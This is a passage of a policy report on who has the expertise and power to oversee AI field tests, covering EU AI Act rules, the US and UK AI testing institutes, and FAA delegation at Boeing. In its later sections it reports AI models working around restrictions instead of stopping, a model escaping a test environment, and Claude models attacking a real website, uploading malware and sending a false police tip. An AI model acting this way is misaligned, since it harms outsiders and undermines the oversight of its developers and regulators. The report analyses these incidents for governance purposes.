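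Texas has a sandbox closer to Utah's. Under House Bill 149, passed in 2025, companies can test AI systems for up to 36 months with some state rules waived, and must report every quarter. The scheme is run by the Department of Information Resources, which mostly looks after the state government's own technology. A company also needs approval from the agency whose rules are involved, and that agency can recommend removing a product that poses an undue risk to the public. Requiring the agency's approval could bring in the relevant expertise early, but in Utah the licensing agency co-signed the agreement and its own medical board was still not told.

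### The testing centre at Binghamton

New York plans to get much of its technical expertise from universities. On 10 November 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, part of the State University of New York (SUNY). She had announced it in January (Spangler, *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says*, 2026). Its researchers will examine whether AI systems are secure, whether people can manipulate them, and whether they produce dangerous results or compromise privacy (CBS News, *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*, 2026).

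The centre has far more money than a typical state AI office. Its funding includes $30 million from Tom Secunda, a co-founder of the financial data company Bloomberg, and $25 million from SUNY and the state, according to a Politico report quoted in Slashdot's *New York Launches Nation's First State AI Testing Program* (2026). The centre can also use Empire AI, a $500 million computing partnership whose board Secunda chairs.

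More than 80 scientists from across the state will contribute to the institute, but not all of them full-time, and many will presumably keep their university jobs. SUNY's *Gov Launches New AI Research Institute* (2026) names two prominent computer scientists, Greg Morrisett of Cornell Tech and Jeannette Wing of Columbia University, as interim directors. Hochul's office hopes that the researchers will scrutinise the safety frameworks that companies submit under the RAISE Act. This would give Gilman's office people who can tell whether a framework's tests support its conclusions, provided that the institute and the office agree on who reads what and how quickly. Researchers with teaching duties may not be available in the 72 hours after an incident.

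Hochul said the stakes were too high "to simply take AI companies at their word". Independent tests can reduce reliance on companies' claims, but testers need access to the models. The RAISE Act requires companies to submit documents and reports but does not require them to provide models for testing. The centre can study openly available models and buy access to commercial ones. It will need the developer's permission to test a model before its release, or with its safeguards switched off to see what it is capable of.

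## The EU AI Act: national authorities supervising real-world tests

Unlike New York's testing centre, EU officials can inspect some field tests of AI without the developer's permission. They can also do so without warning. These powers come from the EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that puts its heaviest requirements on "high-risk" AI systems. These include software that ranks job applicants, marks exams or assesses people for loans, and AI that keeps products such as medical devices safe.

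Developers may test a high-risk AI system on real people before selling it. A test that meets the Act's conditions does not count as putting the product on the market. Each country's market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products against EU law, supervises most of these tests. The rules for these tests began to apply on 2 August 2026, six days after amendments to the Act took effect. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows the changes.

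### Tests inside a sandbox

Articles 57 to 59 cover tests inside a regulatory sandbox similar to Utah's. The developer and the authority agree on a plan, and officials then advise the developer on how to comply with the Act. If the plan includes a test on real people, the two sides must also agree on specific safeguards. The authority can suspend the test temporarily or permanently if it finds a significant risk that the developer cannot effectively reduce.

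The authority cannot fine a developer for breaking the Act if the developer follows the sandbox plan and the official guidance in good faith, though the developer must still pay for any damage to others. Article 59 lets the developer reuse personal data lawfully collected for another purpose if the project serves an important public interest, such as detecting disease. When the sandbox ends, the authority writes an exit report, which the bodies that later assess the product must take "positively into account". Participation has the same legal effect in every EU country, so a badly run sandbox in one country could make a product easier to approve in the other 26.

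Running an AI sandbox well takes unusually broad expertise. Regulatory sandboxes began in British financial regulation in 2016, according to *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Marcelin, 2026). A financial regulator that runs a sandbox already knows finance, but an AI authority might have to supervise a diagnostic tool one month and exam-marking software the next. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) lists capacity as one of three main challenges, along with coordination and making sandboxes attractive to developers.

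### Tests outside a sandbox

Articles 60 and 61 let a developer run its own real-world test. For example, a company that wants to try CV-ranking software on people applying for jobs in Dublin would write a test plan covering the aims, methods, location, participants, duration and monitoring, and send it to the Irish authority for approval. It would also register the test in an EU database under a unique identification number.

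Each applicant must then give informed consent. The company has to explain the purpose of the test, how long it will last and how to have the software's recommendation reversed or disregarded. Applicants can refuse, or withdraw at any time without giving a reason, and can ask the company to delete their data. Qualified people working for the company or the employer must oversee the test. The test can last up to six months, and the company can extend it by up to six more without a new approval if it notifies the authority and explains why.

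If a serious incident occurs, the company must reduce the danger immediately or suspend the test. It must report most incidents to the authority within 15 days, or within 10 if somebody has died.

These protections are stronger than in most of the American cases. Uber did not ask people in Tempe for their consent, and New York City's hiring law requires only a notice. However, someone who badly needs a job may worry that refusing will count against them. Consent is also no evidence of the software's quality, since applicants cannot know whether it ranks women lower than men.

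In law enforcement, a developer can test a system without people's consent if asking for it would make the test impossible. The test must then have no negative effect on them, and the developer must delete their data afterwards. People who do not know about a test cannot complain about it, so the authority has to check these conditions itself.

The public cannot help much with other tests either. Only market surveillance authorities and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can see a registered test unless its developer agrees to publication. Applicants in Dublin would receive the test's identification number but could not normally look it up. For the same reason, outsiders cannot count how many tests are under way.

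The two routes make different demands on officials:

| | Inside a sandbox | Outside a sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Developer and authority agree on it | Developer writes it and asks for approval |
| Time to answer | Three months for an application to join | 30 days for a test plan |
| If the authority does not answer | The Act provides no automatic approval | The plan usually counts as approved |
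| Length of a real-world test | Authority may waive the usual limit | Six months, plus up to six more |
| Fines under the Act | None if the developer follows the plan and guidance in good faith | Possible |

### Powers and staff

Article 76 makes market surveillance authorities responsible for ensuring that real-world tests follow the rules. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 76*, a non-profit's annotated copy, an authority can suspend a test, end it or require changes to any part of it after a serious incident, or if it has other grounds to think that the developer is breaking the conditions. It can also demand information and make unannounced inspections.

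Inside a sandbox, the authority can also waive the time limit and the condition that protects people who are vulnerable because of age or disability. A waiver may be justified, for example when a slow-acting medical treatment needs a longer trial, but the law then depends on officials recognising when a waiver is safe.

Article 70 requires every authority making these judgements to have enough staff "permanently available" with an in-depth understanding of AI, data, cybersecurity, data protection, fundamental rights, and health and safety risks, as well as knowledge of the relevant standards and laws. Few individuals know all of this, so even a small authority needs a team or reliable access to staff at other organisations.

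This is a much clearer requirement than any in Arizona or Texas, but it sets no minimum number of staff and no test of their skills. Each country assesses its own needs every year. Every two years, it must also report to the Commission on its authorities' money and staff and say whether they are adequate, so a government that has underfunded its authority is the one that judges whether the funding is enough. The Commission passes the reports to a board of national representatives, which can discuss them and make recommendations, but Article 70 does not require anyone to publish the reports.

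The first reports were due on 2 August 2025, also the deadline for setting up the authorities. The next are due in August 2027, four months before the first high-risk requirements apply.

### Approval by silence

An authority that is short of staff can lose its chance to examine a test before it starts. Under *Article 60* of the Act, as published by the Future of Life Institute, a test plan counts as approved if the authority has not answered within 30 days. In countries whose law does not provide for tacit approval, however, the developer must wait for an authorisation.

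A hypothetical authority has one assessor, who needs 10 working days to examine a plan properly. Thirty days contain about 21 working days, so the assessor can examine two plans in that time. If six arrive together, the other four go ahead unexamined.

The authority would need three assessors to finish all six on time, even though one could handle about 20 plans a year if they arrived evenly. It therefore needs enough staff for its busiest month, and a budget based on the yearly average would be too small. Developers' plans might well arrive in clusters, for example when a new AI model makes many new products possible at once.

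The assessor could limit the damage by spending half a day on each plan, then fully examining the riskiest. The assessor could also keep reading after the deadline, because the authority can still suspend a test that breaks the conditions. But the sixth review would take until the end of the twelfth week, when the test could already have been running for almost eight weeks. The authority could also object to the plans it had no time to read, but it must state its grounds and explain how the developer can challenge them, and a shortage of staff is unlikely to be a convincing ground.

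The rule has a reasonable purpose. Some early applicants for American drone exemptions waited for months, and a small company could run out of money in that time. A deadline also gives the authority a reason to hire staff. But if it doesn't hire them, the developer in effect certifies its own plan, because approval comes on time even if nobody has read it. The people in the test then bear the risk.

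A better rule would let the authority extend the deadline once, by a fixed period, if it explained why. Developers would still know the latest date they could expect an answer. The rule could also exclude tests conducted without consent from automatic approval.

### Slow preparation

Most countries were late even to name their authorities. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study of their plans, found that most were behind schedule a week before the August 2025 deadline. In March 2026 the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that only eight of the 27 member states were on the Commission's list of national contact points.

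The Act requires countries to designate two kinds of authority, one to supervise the market and the other to appoint and monitor the bodies that certify products. By 17 June 2026, nine countries had designated both, according to a Future of Life Institute tracker. Another 12 had proposed laws, made announcements or appointed one authority, and six had appointed neither. The same month, Cullen International's *Status of national AI laws across Europe* (2026) found that half of the 21 countries it surveyed had proposed laws to implement the Act's core provisions.

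Some of these classifications are disputed. The tracker lists Denmark among the nine, under a law that took effect in August 2025. But *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler*, published in the Danish newspaper B.T. on 6 August 2026, states that Denmark had not yet designated a national supervisor. The law may have assigned only some of the Act's tasks, which would explain the difference.

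However, all 27 countries had named the bodies that protect fundamental rights under the Act. This was probably easier because they could list existing institutions, such as data protection authorities and ombudsmen. After a country names a body by decree or law, it still needs money and several months to recruit people who can examine a test plan.

Countries have organised the work differently. Cyprus gave all of it to its Commissioner of Communications. Ireland named 15 existing bodies as market surveillance authorities and planned a national AI office to coordinate them. Germany chose its Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecommunications and energy, but in June the bill to appoint it still needed parliament's approval.

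The number of authorities affects how many specialists a country needs. If each of Ireland's 15 bodies hired one AI specialist, six test plans sent to the same body would overwhelm its only assessor, while the other 14 specialists might have nothing to do. Cyprus avoids this problem because its communications regulator is the single authority, but the regulator will have to find medical knowledge elsewhere if somebody wants to test a diagnostic tool. Ireland's model works best if the new office can move staff between bodies.

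It is not clear from public information whether any of the three has enough staff. The reports that countries must send the Commission under Article 70 would be good evidence, but an independent test would be better. Someone could send each authority the same invented test plan, containing a few serious flaws, and count how many of them its staff found within 30 days.

Some authorities have started practising. Lithuania has launched sandbox pilots, according to the tracker. *AI regulatory sandboxes*, from Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, describes a sandbox simulation and the regulator's part in an EU pilot project. Pilots and simulations are a sensible way to train staff before they handle real cases under the law, but a pilot with a few willing companies shows little about how an authority will cope with a sudden rush of plans.

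### What changed in 2026

The EU responded to the delays mainly by extending deadlines. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, moved the main requirements for high-risk uses such as hiring from August 2026 to December 2027. The date for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices is now August 2028. The preamble gives delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities as the reasons. Each country also got another year, until 2 August 2027, to open or join a sandbox.

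The delay was probably unavoidable, because requirements that nobody can check mostly burden honest companies. But it gives companies less reason to run a supervised test. Until December 2027, a company can put hiring software on the market without meeting the high-risk requirements, although the Act's bans and other laws still apply. The requirements will not apply to that software later either, unless the company significantly changes its design or a public authority uses it. A company in a hurry might therefore prefer to launch its product rather than seek approval for a test.

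The amendments also allow more kinds of test. Article 60 now covers AI in products such as medical devices, so national authorities may receive a wider range of plans, and the 30-day rule remains. A new Article 60a lets countries permit field tests of AI in vehicles, aircraft and machinery. The developer and the authority must agree on the plan for these tests, so the authority's silence does not count as approval. Article 60a also omits the condition that people can reverse the AI's decisions, presumably because the effects of a collision can't be reversed. Consent is still required, but only from participants, and it is unclear whether a pedestrian who crosses in front of a test car counts as one.

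Finally, the amendments gave more work to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that already supervised general-purpose models, which are large models that can power many products. The office is now solely responsible for most AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, and for AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. It may also set up its own sandbox for these systems. If OpenAI sold a hiring tool based on its own model, the AI Office would supervise OpenAI, while national authorities would supervise the employers that used the tool. If a small French company built a similar tool on OpenAI's model, a French authority would supervise that company.

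This division leaves some doubt about who supervises field tests. Article 60 still requires developers to send their plans to the authority in the country where the test will take place, even if the AI Office has exclusive responsibility for the system. If a national authority suspects that such a system breaks the law, it can ask the AI Office to step in. The office has up to four months to say whether it will, which is two-thirds of the normal length of a test.

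### Brussels or national regulators?

The AI Office has strong powers over the systems it supervises. It can inspect a company's premises, impose fines and order the company to give it access. However, it has limited staff for a continent-wide job. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the office's evaluation unit had 36 people when its powers over the most capable models began in August. That is nine times as many as the American road safety agency's automation office had at its smallest, but the unit mainly works on general-purpose models, which are hard to evaluate. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) described criticism of the Commission over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

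Under the amended Act, the office is to receive "adequate resources", but the EU's normal budget process determines the amount. The office can recover the cost of its supervision from companies that break the rules, but only after it has found a violation, so it cannot rely on that money to pay for routine reviews of test plans.

The argument for central supervision resembles the one for federal rules on self-driving cars. It is strongest for products built on the same few models. If a model invents facts about people's careers, hiring tools based on it may do so in both Dublin and Athens. A single team can also divide the work among its members when several test plans arrive at once. Central supervision would also stop developers from choosing to test in whichever country has the slowest authority and treats a test as approved if the authority doesn't respond in time.

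National sector regulators know more about the places and people involved than a central team in Brussels would. A medicines agency understands how a hospital uses a diagnostic tool, and a labour inspectorate knows which questions an employer may legally ask. They can visit the site, speak to participants in their own language and notice when a safeguard in the plan is missing in practice. In Utah, local doctors and pharmacists caught a problem that the state's AI office had missed, and a team in Brussels might easily miss similar problems.

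On balance, it is better for national regulators to decide on tests and inspect them, and for a central team to examine the underlying models and help when too many plans arrive. The Act already provides much of what this would require. Countries can call on a panel of independent scientific experts, though they may have to pay for it, and the Commission must designate testing facilities that can advise them. But a national authority that needs this help with a test plan has to find the right expert, agree on terms and get an answer within the same 30 days.

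## American and British AI testing institutes: expertise without power to compel

The EU has strong legal powers over AI but is still looking for experts to use them, whereas the United States and Britain started by hiring experts. Each has a government institute whose specialists test the most capable AI models, often before release. Neither institute can require a developer to hand over a model, block its release or order the developer to fix it. Releasing such a model is much like starting a field test, because millions of people begin to use a system whose abilities its developer only partly knows.

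### What the American centre does

The American institute has had three names. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reports that it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, with more emphasis on AI's commercial potential. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The institute is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

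NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's duties. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests of AI abilities that could threaten national security, such as help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models and helps industry write voluntary standards. Nothing on the list lets it compel a company to do anything. The centre is also supposed to be industry's "primary point of contact" in government and to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. These roles are in tension with judging the same companies' products.

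Many people consider CAISI's staff among the strongest technical talent in Washington, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article from the AI policy news site Transformer. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead work on model alignment at OpenAI.

The centre can also work quickly. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, on 16 June 2026. About three weeks later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged it roughly equal to a model OpenAI had released in December 2025. The comparison gives officials an idea of how long only American companies have an ability before it becomes available to everyone.

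In July the centre and its British counterpart tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared after the model's release on 16 July but before the planned release of its weights by 27 July. It found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. In August an outside researcher reported that Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment onto the open internet, according to a letter to the Commerce Department from Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman. The two institutes had found a related weakness within days, but they could only publish it.

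### Three heads in four months

In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new head, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer attributes this partly to hostility towards his former employer, Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Axios' *Scoop* quotes a Commerce Department official as saying the appointment had always been temporary. NIST's director became acting head, and the department expected to name a permanent one within weeks. Almost 16 weeks later it had not named one, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report.

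The centre also lost much of its ability to speak publicly about its work. In May it signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described this as a sharp change for an administration that had favoured speed. Later that month, the Commerce Department removed a description of the agreements from its website without explanation. In June, administration officials told the centre to pause its public reports on models while they carried out a new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of those officials.

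The centre still publishes some research, although the Associated Press wrote in November that it had stopped. NIST's website lists the centre's July assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, an item on a Z.ai model released in August, and new guidance for developers. However, the centre seems to have stopped reporting on American models. This is a greater loss than the end of its reports on Chinese models would be, because any competent laboratory can download and test an open-weight Chinese model, whereas the centre may see an American one before outsiders can.

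Even the reports on Chinese models have become narrower. Khanna complained that the centre had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship, although the administration had instructed it in the AI Action Plan to publish them where appropriate.

### Export controls without the testers

The executive order of 2 June gave an important part of the testing to other agencies. It lets companies voluntarily give the government access to a model up to 30 days before its wider release. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) must develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities and decide which models it covers. The NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers, according to a letter from Republican senator Budd (2026).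 Budd asked the White House to let the centre keep working alongside these agencies and to publish its research where possible.

The NSA has deep expertise in cybersecurity. CISA is in worse shape. The administration has cut its staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that some officials believed the order assigned a new group to do what the AI testing centre was already doing.

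On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. It allowed them back on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes this as licensing in practice, though the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

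The federal government could therefore stop a model quickly, and the department that did so employed the government's best-known testers. But Transformer reports that they had little influence on the decision. The centre seems to have tested the model days before its withdrawal, and Fall was reportedly briefed on its capabilities. The outcome depended on a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. This account relies partly on anonymous sources, so the test results may have mattered more than it suggests. Politicians also have to weigh trade and diplomacy, which cyber tests don't measure. Still, a published assessment would have let outsiders judge whether the danger justified withdrawing the models for 19 days.

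A developer that has watched a competitor lose its best models for almost three weeks has a strong reason to volunteer for tests, but it cannot easily know what would satisfy the government. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that officials were still withholding the details. AI developers may therefore face a standard that they are not allowed to read. This differs from the problem in Arizona, where the experts whom the NTSB wanted the state to consult would have lacked an agreed standard.

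### Closer to the White House

In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which summarises a report by The Information. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science policy director. About six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House arrangement was informal.

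The argument for the move is that the testers would be present when officials make decisions. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need for this, and the events of June support that claim. The move might also bring the testers more money by making them more prominent.

The UK AI Security Institute has no direct regulatory powers either, but it shows that close ties to government can work. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre. Transformer notes that OpenAI's document on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American centre. The centre may still have found some, because companies choose what to publish and it may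 report some findings privately.

Critics of the American plan fear that officials will alter or bury findings that the AI industry dislikes. The administration openly prefers working with AI companies to regulating them, an approach the vice president has praised (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). One of the two men who would supervise the testers reportedly helped to stop their publications.

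The British institute still publishes detailed results about American models, which makes it hard for anyone in government to soften them unnoticed. The move would give the American testers access to decision-makers, but they would already have lost that protection, and the White House can replace their leadership within a week. The loss of independence would probably outweigh the gain in influence. The move would be much less troubling if Congress gave the centre a right to publish, with exceptions for details that would help an attacker.

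### Money and staff

Estimates of the gap between the two institutes' budgets differ mainly because one includes a loan. The Associated Press puts the American centre's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget. Transformer adds half of a $10 million federal technology fund loan that is spread over two years, and describes British funding as almost six times as large.

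| | Allocation only | Allocation plus loan |
|---|---|---|
| American centre, per year | $10 million | $15 million |
| British budget as a multiple | About 8 | Almost 6 |
| Implied British budget | About $80 million | Just under $90 million |

Both ratios therefore fit a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million. The lower ratio is the better guide to what the two institutes can spend this year, and the higher one to their lasting support.

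The British institute has more than three times as many staff as the American one and up to about twice as much money per employee. It can spend the extra money on salaries or computing time, both major expenses in testing large models.

Pay is a serious problem in Washington. According to *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a brief from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, the pay limit for most federal employees was $195,200 in 2025, while the median software engineer at an AI company earned over $500,000. Recruits from industry may also have to sell most of their shares in technology companies. If the centre spent its whole $10 million on salaries at the federal limit, it could employ 51 people and would have nothing left for computers. Some specialists, such as Christiano, accept the lower pay, but an office that depends on such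 people can lose them quickly if its work stops mattering.

### What a simulated network can establish

The British institute, UK AISI, tests models' cyber abilities in two ways. Narrow tasks measure particular skills at four levels of difficulty. "Cyber ranges" are simulated computer networks in which a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack over many steps. The ranges give better evidence of what a model could do alone, because a model that can find a weakness in one program may still fail to use it to take over a company's network.

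On 1 December 2026 the institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Zero Energy, its hardest range, imitates a well-defended company network with no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models took over the network without help in every completed run, and both did original security research in the process. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. No model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network until Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in April.

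OpenAI had given both models its "Critical" rating for cyber risk, and the institute's tests support that rating with outside evidence that a safety case on paper could not provide. They also measured the cost of an attack, and almost any criminal could afford $168. But the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network, so the tests don't show how often an ordinary customer could misuse the released product or whether an alert security team would have caught the attack.

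The institute also set up the range incorrectly, so the models started with more access to the network than it had intended. Their success therefore does not prove that they could have broken in from the planned starting point. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is still informative if that model had the same advantage.

Experts who build complicated tests will sometimes get them wrong. The British institute disclosed the error, so readers can discount the result. If an agency makes the same mistake in a classified test, only people with clearance can notice it, and a company that loses access to its market because of the result may be unable to challenge it.

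### A false tip in Philadelphia

Anthropic's testers made more consequential mistakes. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes evaluations in which the company told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access. An outside partner had built the evaluations, and a configuration error connected them to the real internet. One model uploaded a malicious software package to a public library, and another attacked a real company's website in four runs. Anthropic says it notified everyone affected. A test that should have stayed on the developer's premises accidentally became a field test that nobody had permitted or set conditions for.

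On 9 October 2026 Anthropic disclosed further cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

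In one of these cases, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The website's operators marked it as spam, so it did little harm. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), about two months passed before Anthropic detected and reported the incident, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

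The police had the tip but apparently did not know that an AI system had written it. To them it looked like any other junk message. Only Anthropic could search the logs that connected the message to a test. No public body had the access to search hundreds of millions of transcripts, so each of these discoveries depended on the company's willingness to look.

It is also hard to find a public body that had a right to be told about the incident. The federal centre can ask for information under voluntary agreements, but it has no general right to incident reports. California's SB 53 requires reports of critical safety incidents, and a false tip that ended up in a spam folder probably does not qualify. New York had not begun enforcing its 72-hour reporting rule. The police were the injured party and had no supervisory role.

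A week after Anthropic's disclosure, the centre, the NSA and CISA published guidance on such incidents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) defines a "control incident" as an AI agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. Its examples include unauthorised contact with outsiders, which fits the Philadelphia tip. It also recommends restricting an agent's network access to a list of approved sites where possible, which might have prevented the tip.

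The guidance lists ten voluntary practices, one of which is "Notify Government". NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides for a government workshop in May, had defined incident reporting as a formal notification to a "designated government body", but no federal law appears to have designated one for incidents like these. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work.

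A reporting duty would have solved only part of the problem. If a 72-hour deadline starts when the company discovers an incident, it does not shorten the weeks before anyone notices. To do that, the law would have to require companies to monitor what their agents do during tests, and someone outside the company would need to check that the monitoring works.

### Should Washington displace state AI laws?

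One argument for federal pre-emption of state AI laws is that the federal government has the experts. For laws on the most capable models, this is partly true. The same model is on sale in every state, the NSA knows things about cyberattacks that no state can know, and New York's oversight office hired its first full-time employee only in September 2026.

The argument is much weaker for laws on how people use AI. The federal centre focuses on cyberattacks and weapons, and nothing in its mandate suggests it could audit a program that ranks job applicants or judge which prescriptions a chatbot can safely renew. Federal expertise in frontier models is therefore no reason to override a state's rules on hiring or medicine.

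Expertise alone does not give an institute the capacity to supervise testing, even of frontier models. In 2026 the centre's specialists had no power to obtain a model, little influence on the most important federal decision about one, and less freedom to publish than the year before. Organisations with quite different politics consider the centre under-equipped. The America First Policy Institute objects that it lacks a statutory basis and proper funding. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a new laboratory on the grounds that no federal institution has the necessary flexibility, scale and technical depth.

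The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would combine pre-emption with a stronger centre. It would authorise $100 million for the centre and have it license independent verifiers to audit developers' models. Developers would have to hire an auditor but could ignore its advice. Transformer reports that most Democrats found the pre-emption clause too broad, which left the draft with almost no chance of passing in the current Congress.

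A separate and more realistic bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would give the centre a basis in law and raise its funding to $20 million, a fifth of the amount in the draft. A House spending limit prevented supporters from adding more. The bill would also order a study of whether the centre needs more powers, instead of granting them. New York's university testing centre starts with at least $55 million, although that presumably has to last for several years.

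The administration's main alternative to state laws is the industry accord of September 2026. Trump asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing", and the Associated Press found that his administration had not explained how it would monitor them. The arrangement is close to self-certification. If Congress overrode the California and New York laws now, developers' reporting of critical incidents, which is required within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, would become voluntary.

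Companies have a fair complaint that they may have to report one incident to several states under different deadlines. Congress could fix this by making reports to the federal centre compulsory, requiring the centre to pass them to the states at once, and letting one federal report satisfy every state's reporting rule. The centre's specialists would then learn of incidents that companies can now choose not to report to them, and states would keep their power to act if the federal government did nothing.

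## Ways of supplying the missing competence

A supervising body that cannot judge a field test itself can borrow expertise from the company or a private auditor, or hire its own experts. Legislators can also withhold a power from the body until it has shown that it can exercise that power, as American nuclear law does with the states. Each arrangement supplies only part of the capacity the body needs.

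| | Expertise | Staff | Information | Legal power | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation to company employees | Supplies it | Supplies them | The company has it, but officials may not | No change | Weakens it |
| Independent verifiers | Supply it | Supply them | Only with a right of access | No change | Depends on who chooses and pays them |
| Proof of competence before a transfer of power | Tests for it | Tests for them | Tests whether officials can obtain it | Transfers it | Adds an outside check |
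| Public experts | Supply it | Only with steady funding | Help officials ask for it | Only through a new law | Protects against companies more than politicians |

### Boeing employees as official inspectors

Federal law lets the FAA delegate the tests and inspections needed to certify an aircraft to qualified people outside the government. At Boeing, a unit of company employees does this work. If Boeing has to show that a flight-control system meets a regulation, an engineer in the unit, paid by Boeing, can examine the evidence and make the official finding on the FAA's behalf. The FAA chooses which findings to make itself, supervises the unit and can take the work back, so it has more control than it would under self-certification.

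The FAA approved the first 737 MAX in March 2017, after Boeing's unit had done most of the certification work. One of the planes crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing everyone on board both. In both crashes, software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down.

The FAA asked a team from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to examine how it had certified the 737 MAX's flight controls. According to the team's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (Joint Authorities Technical Review, 2019), Boeing designed MCAS for high-speed turns and later modified it to act at low speeds too. The certification documents did not keep up with the change, and nobody worked out how the more aggressive version might add to the pilots' workload. Boeing also assumed that pilots would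 respond immediately to the heavy forces on their controls, but the pilots on the accident flights did not.

*Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight* (Gates, 2021) describes how little the FAA knew about Boeing's MCAS software. The agency relied on Boeing to identify which changes from earlier 737s were significant, and because Boeing did not list MCAS, the FAA did not focus on it. The FAA's test pilots learned of the low-speed version in the summer of 2016. Boeing mentioned it in briefings but played down its importance. The FAA's engineers did not fully understand the software until after the first crash.

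They began asking detailed questions in January 2019, nearly 20 months after the plane entered service. They concluded that Boeing's information was so unclear and incomplete that an independent reviewer could not have fully understood how MCAS worked. FAA managers were still reviewing this conclusion when the second plane crashed.

The FAA's Boeing office had 47 staff, of whom 25 were engineers or technical project managers. Boeing's unit had 1,500 staff, or 60 for every engineer or technical project manager in the FAA office. The FAA office also had to make the findings it had not delegated. The international team thought a lack of resources might have left too few FAA specialists on the project, and it found that some of the office's engineers had limited knowledge of key technical aspects.

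The team concluded that, with adequate supervision, the extent of delegation "does not in itself compromise safety". Most aviation authorities use delegation, and only one passenger on an American airline had died in an accident in more than ten years.

More engineers would probably have helped, but the FAA's test pilots already knew about the change to MCAS. The agency failed to pass that knowledge to the people assessing the software, and it let Boeing's list of significant changes determine what they examined. This is the characteristic danger of delegation, because when a company's employees do the detailed work, officials can lose the knowledge they would need to notice that the company has left something out.

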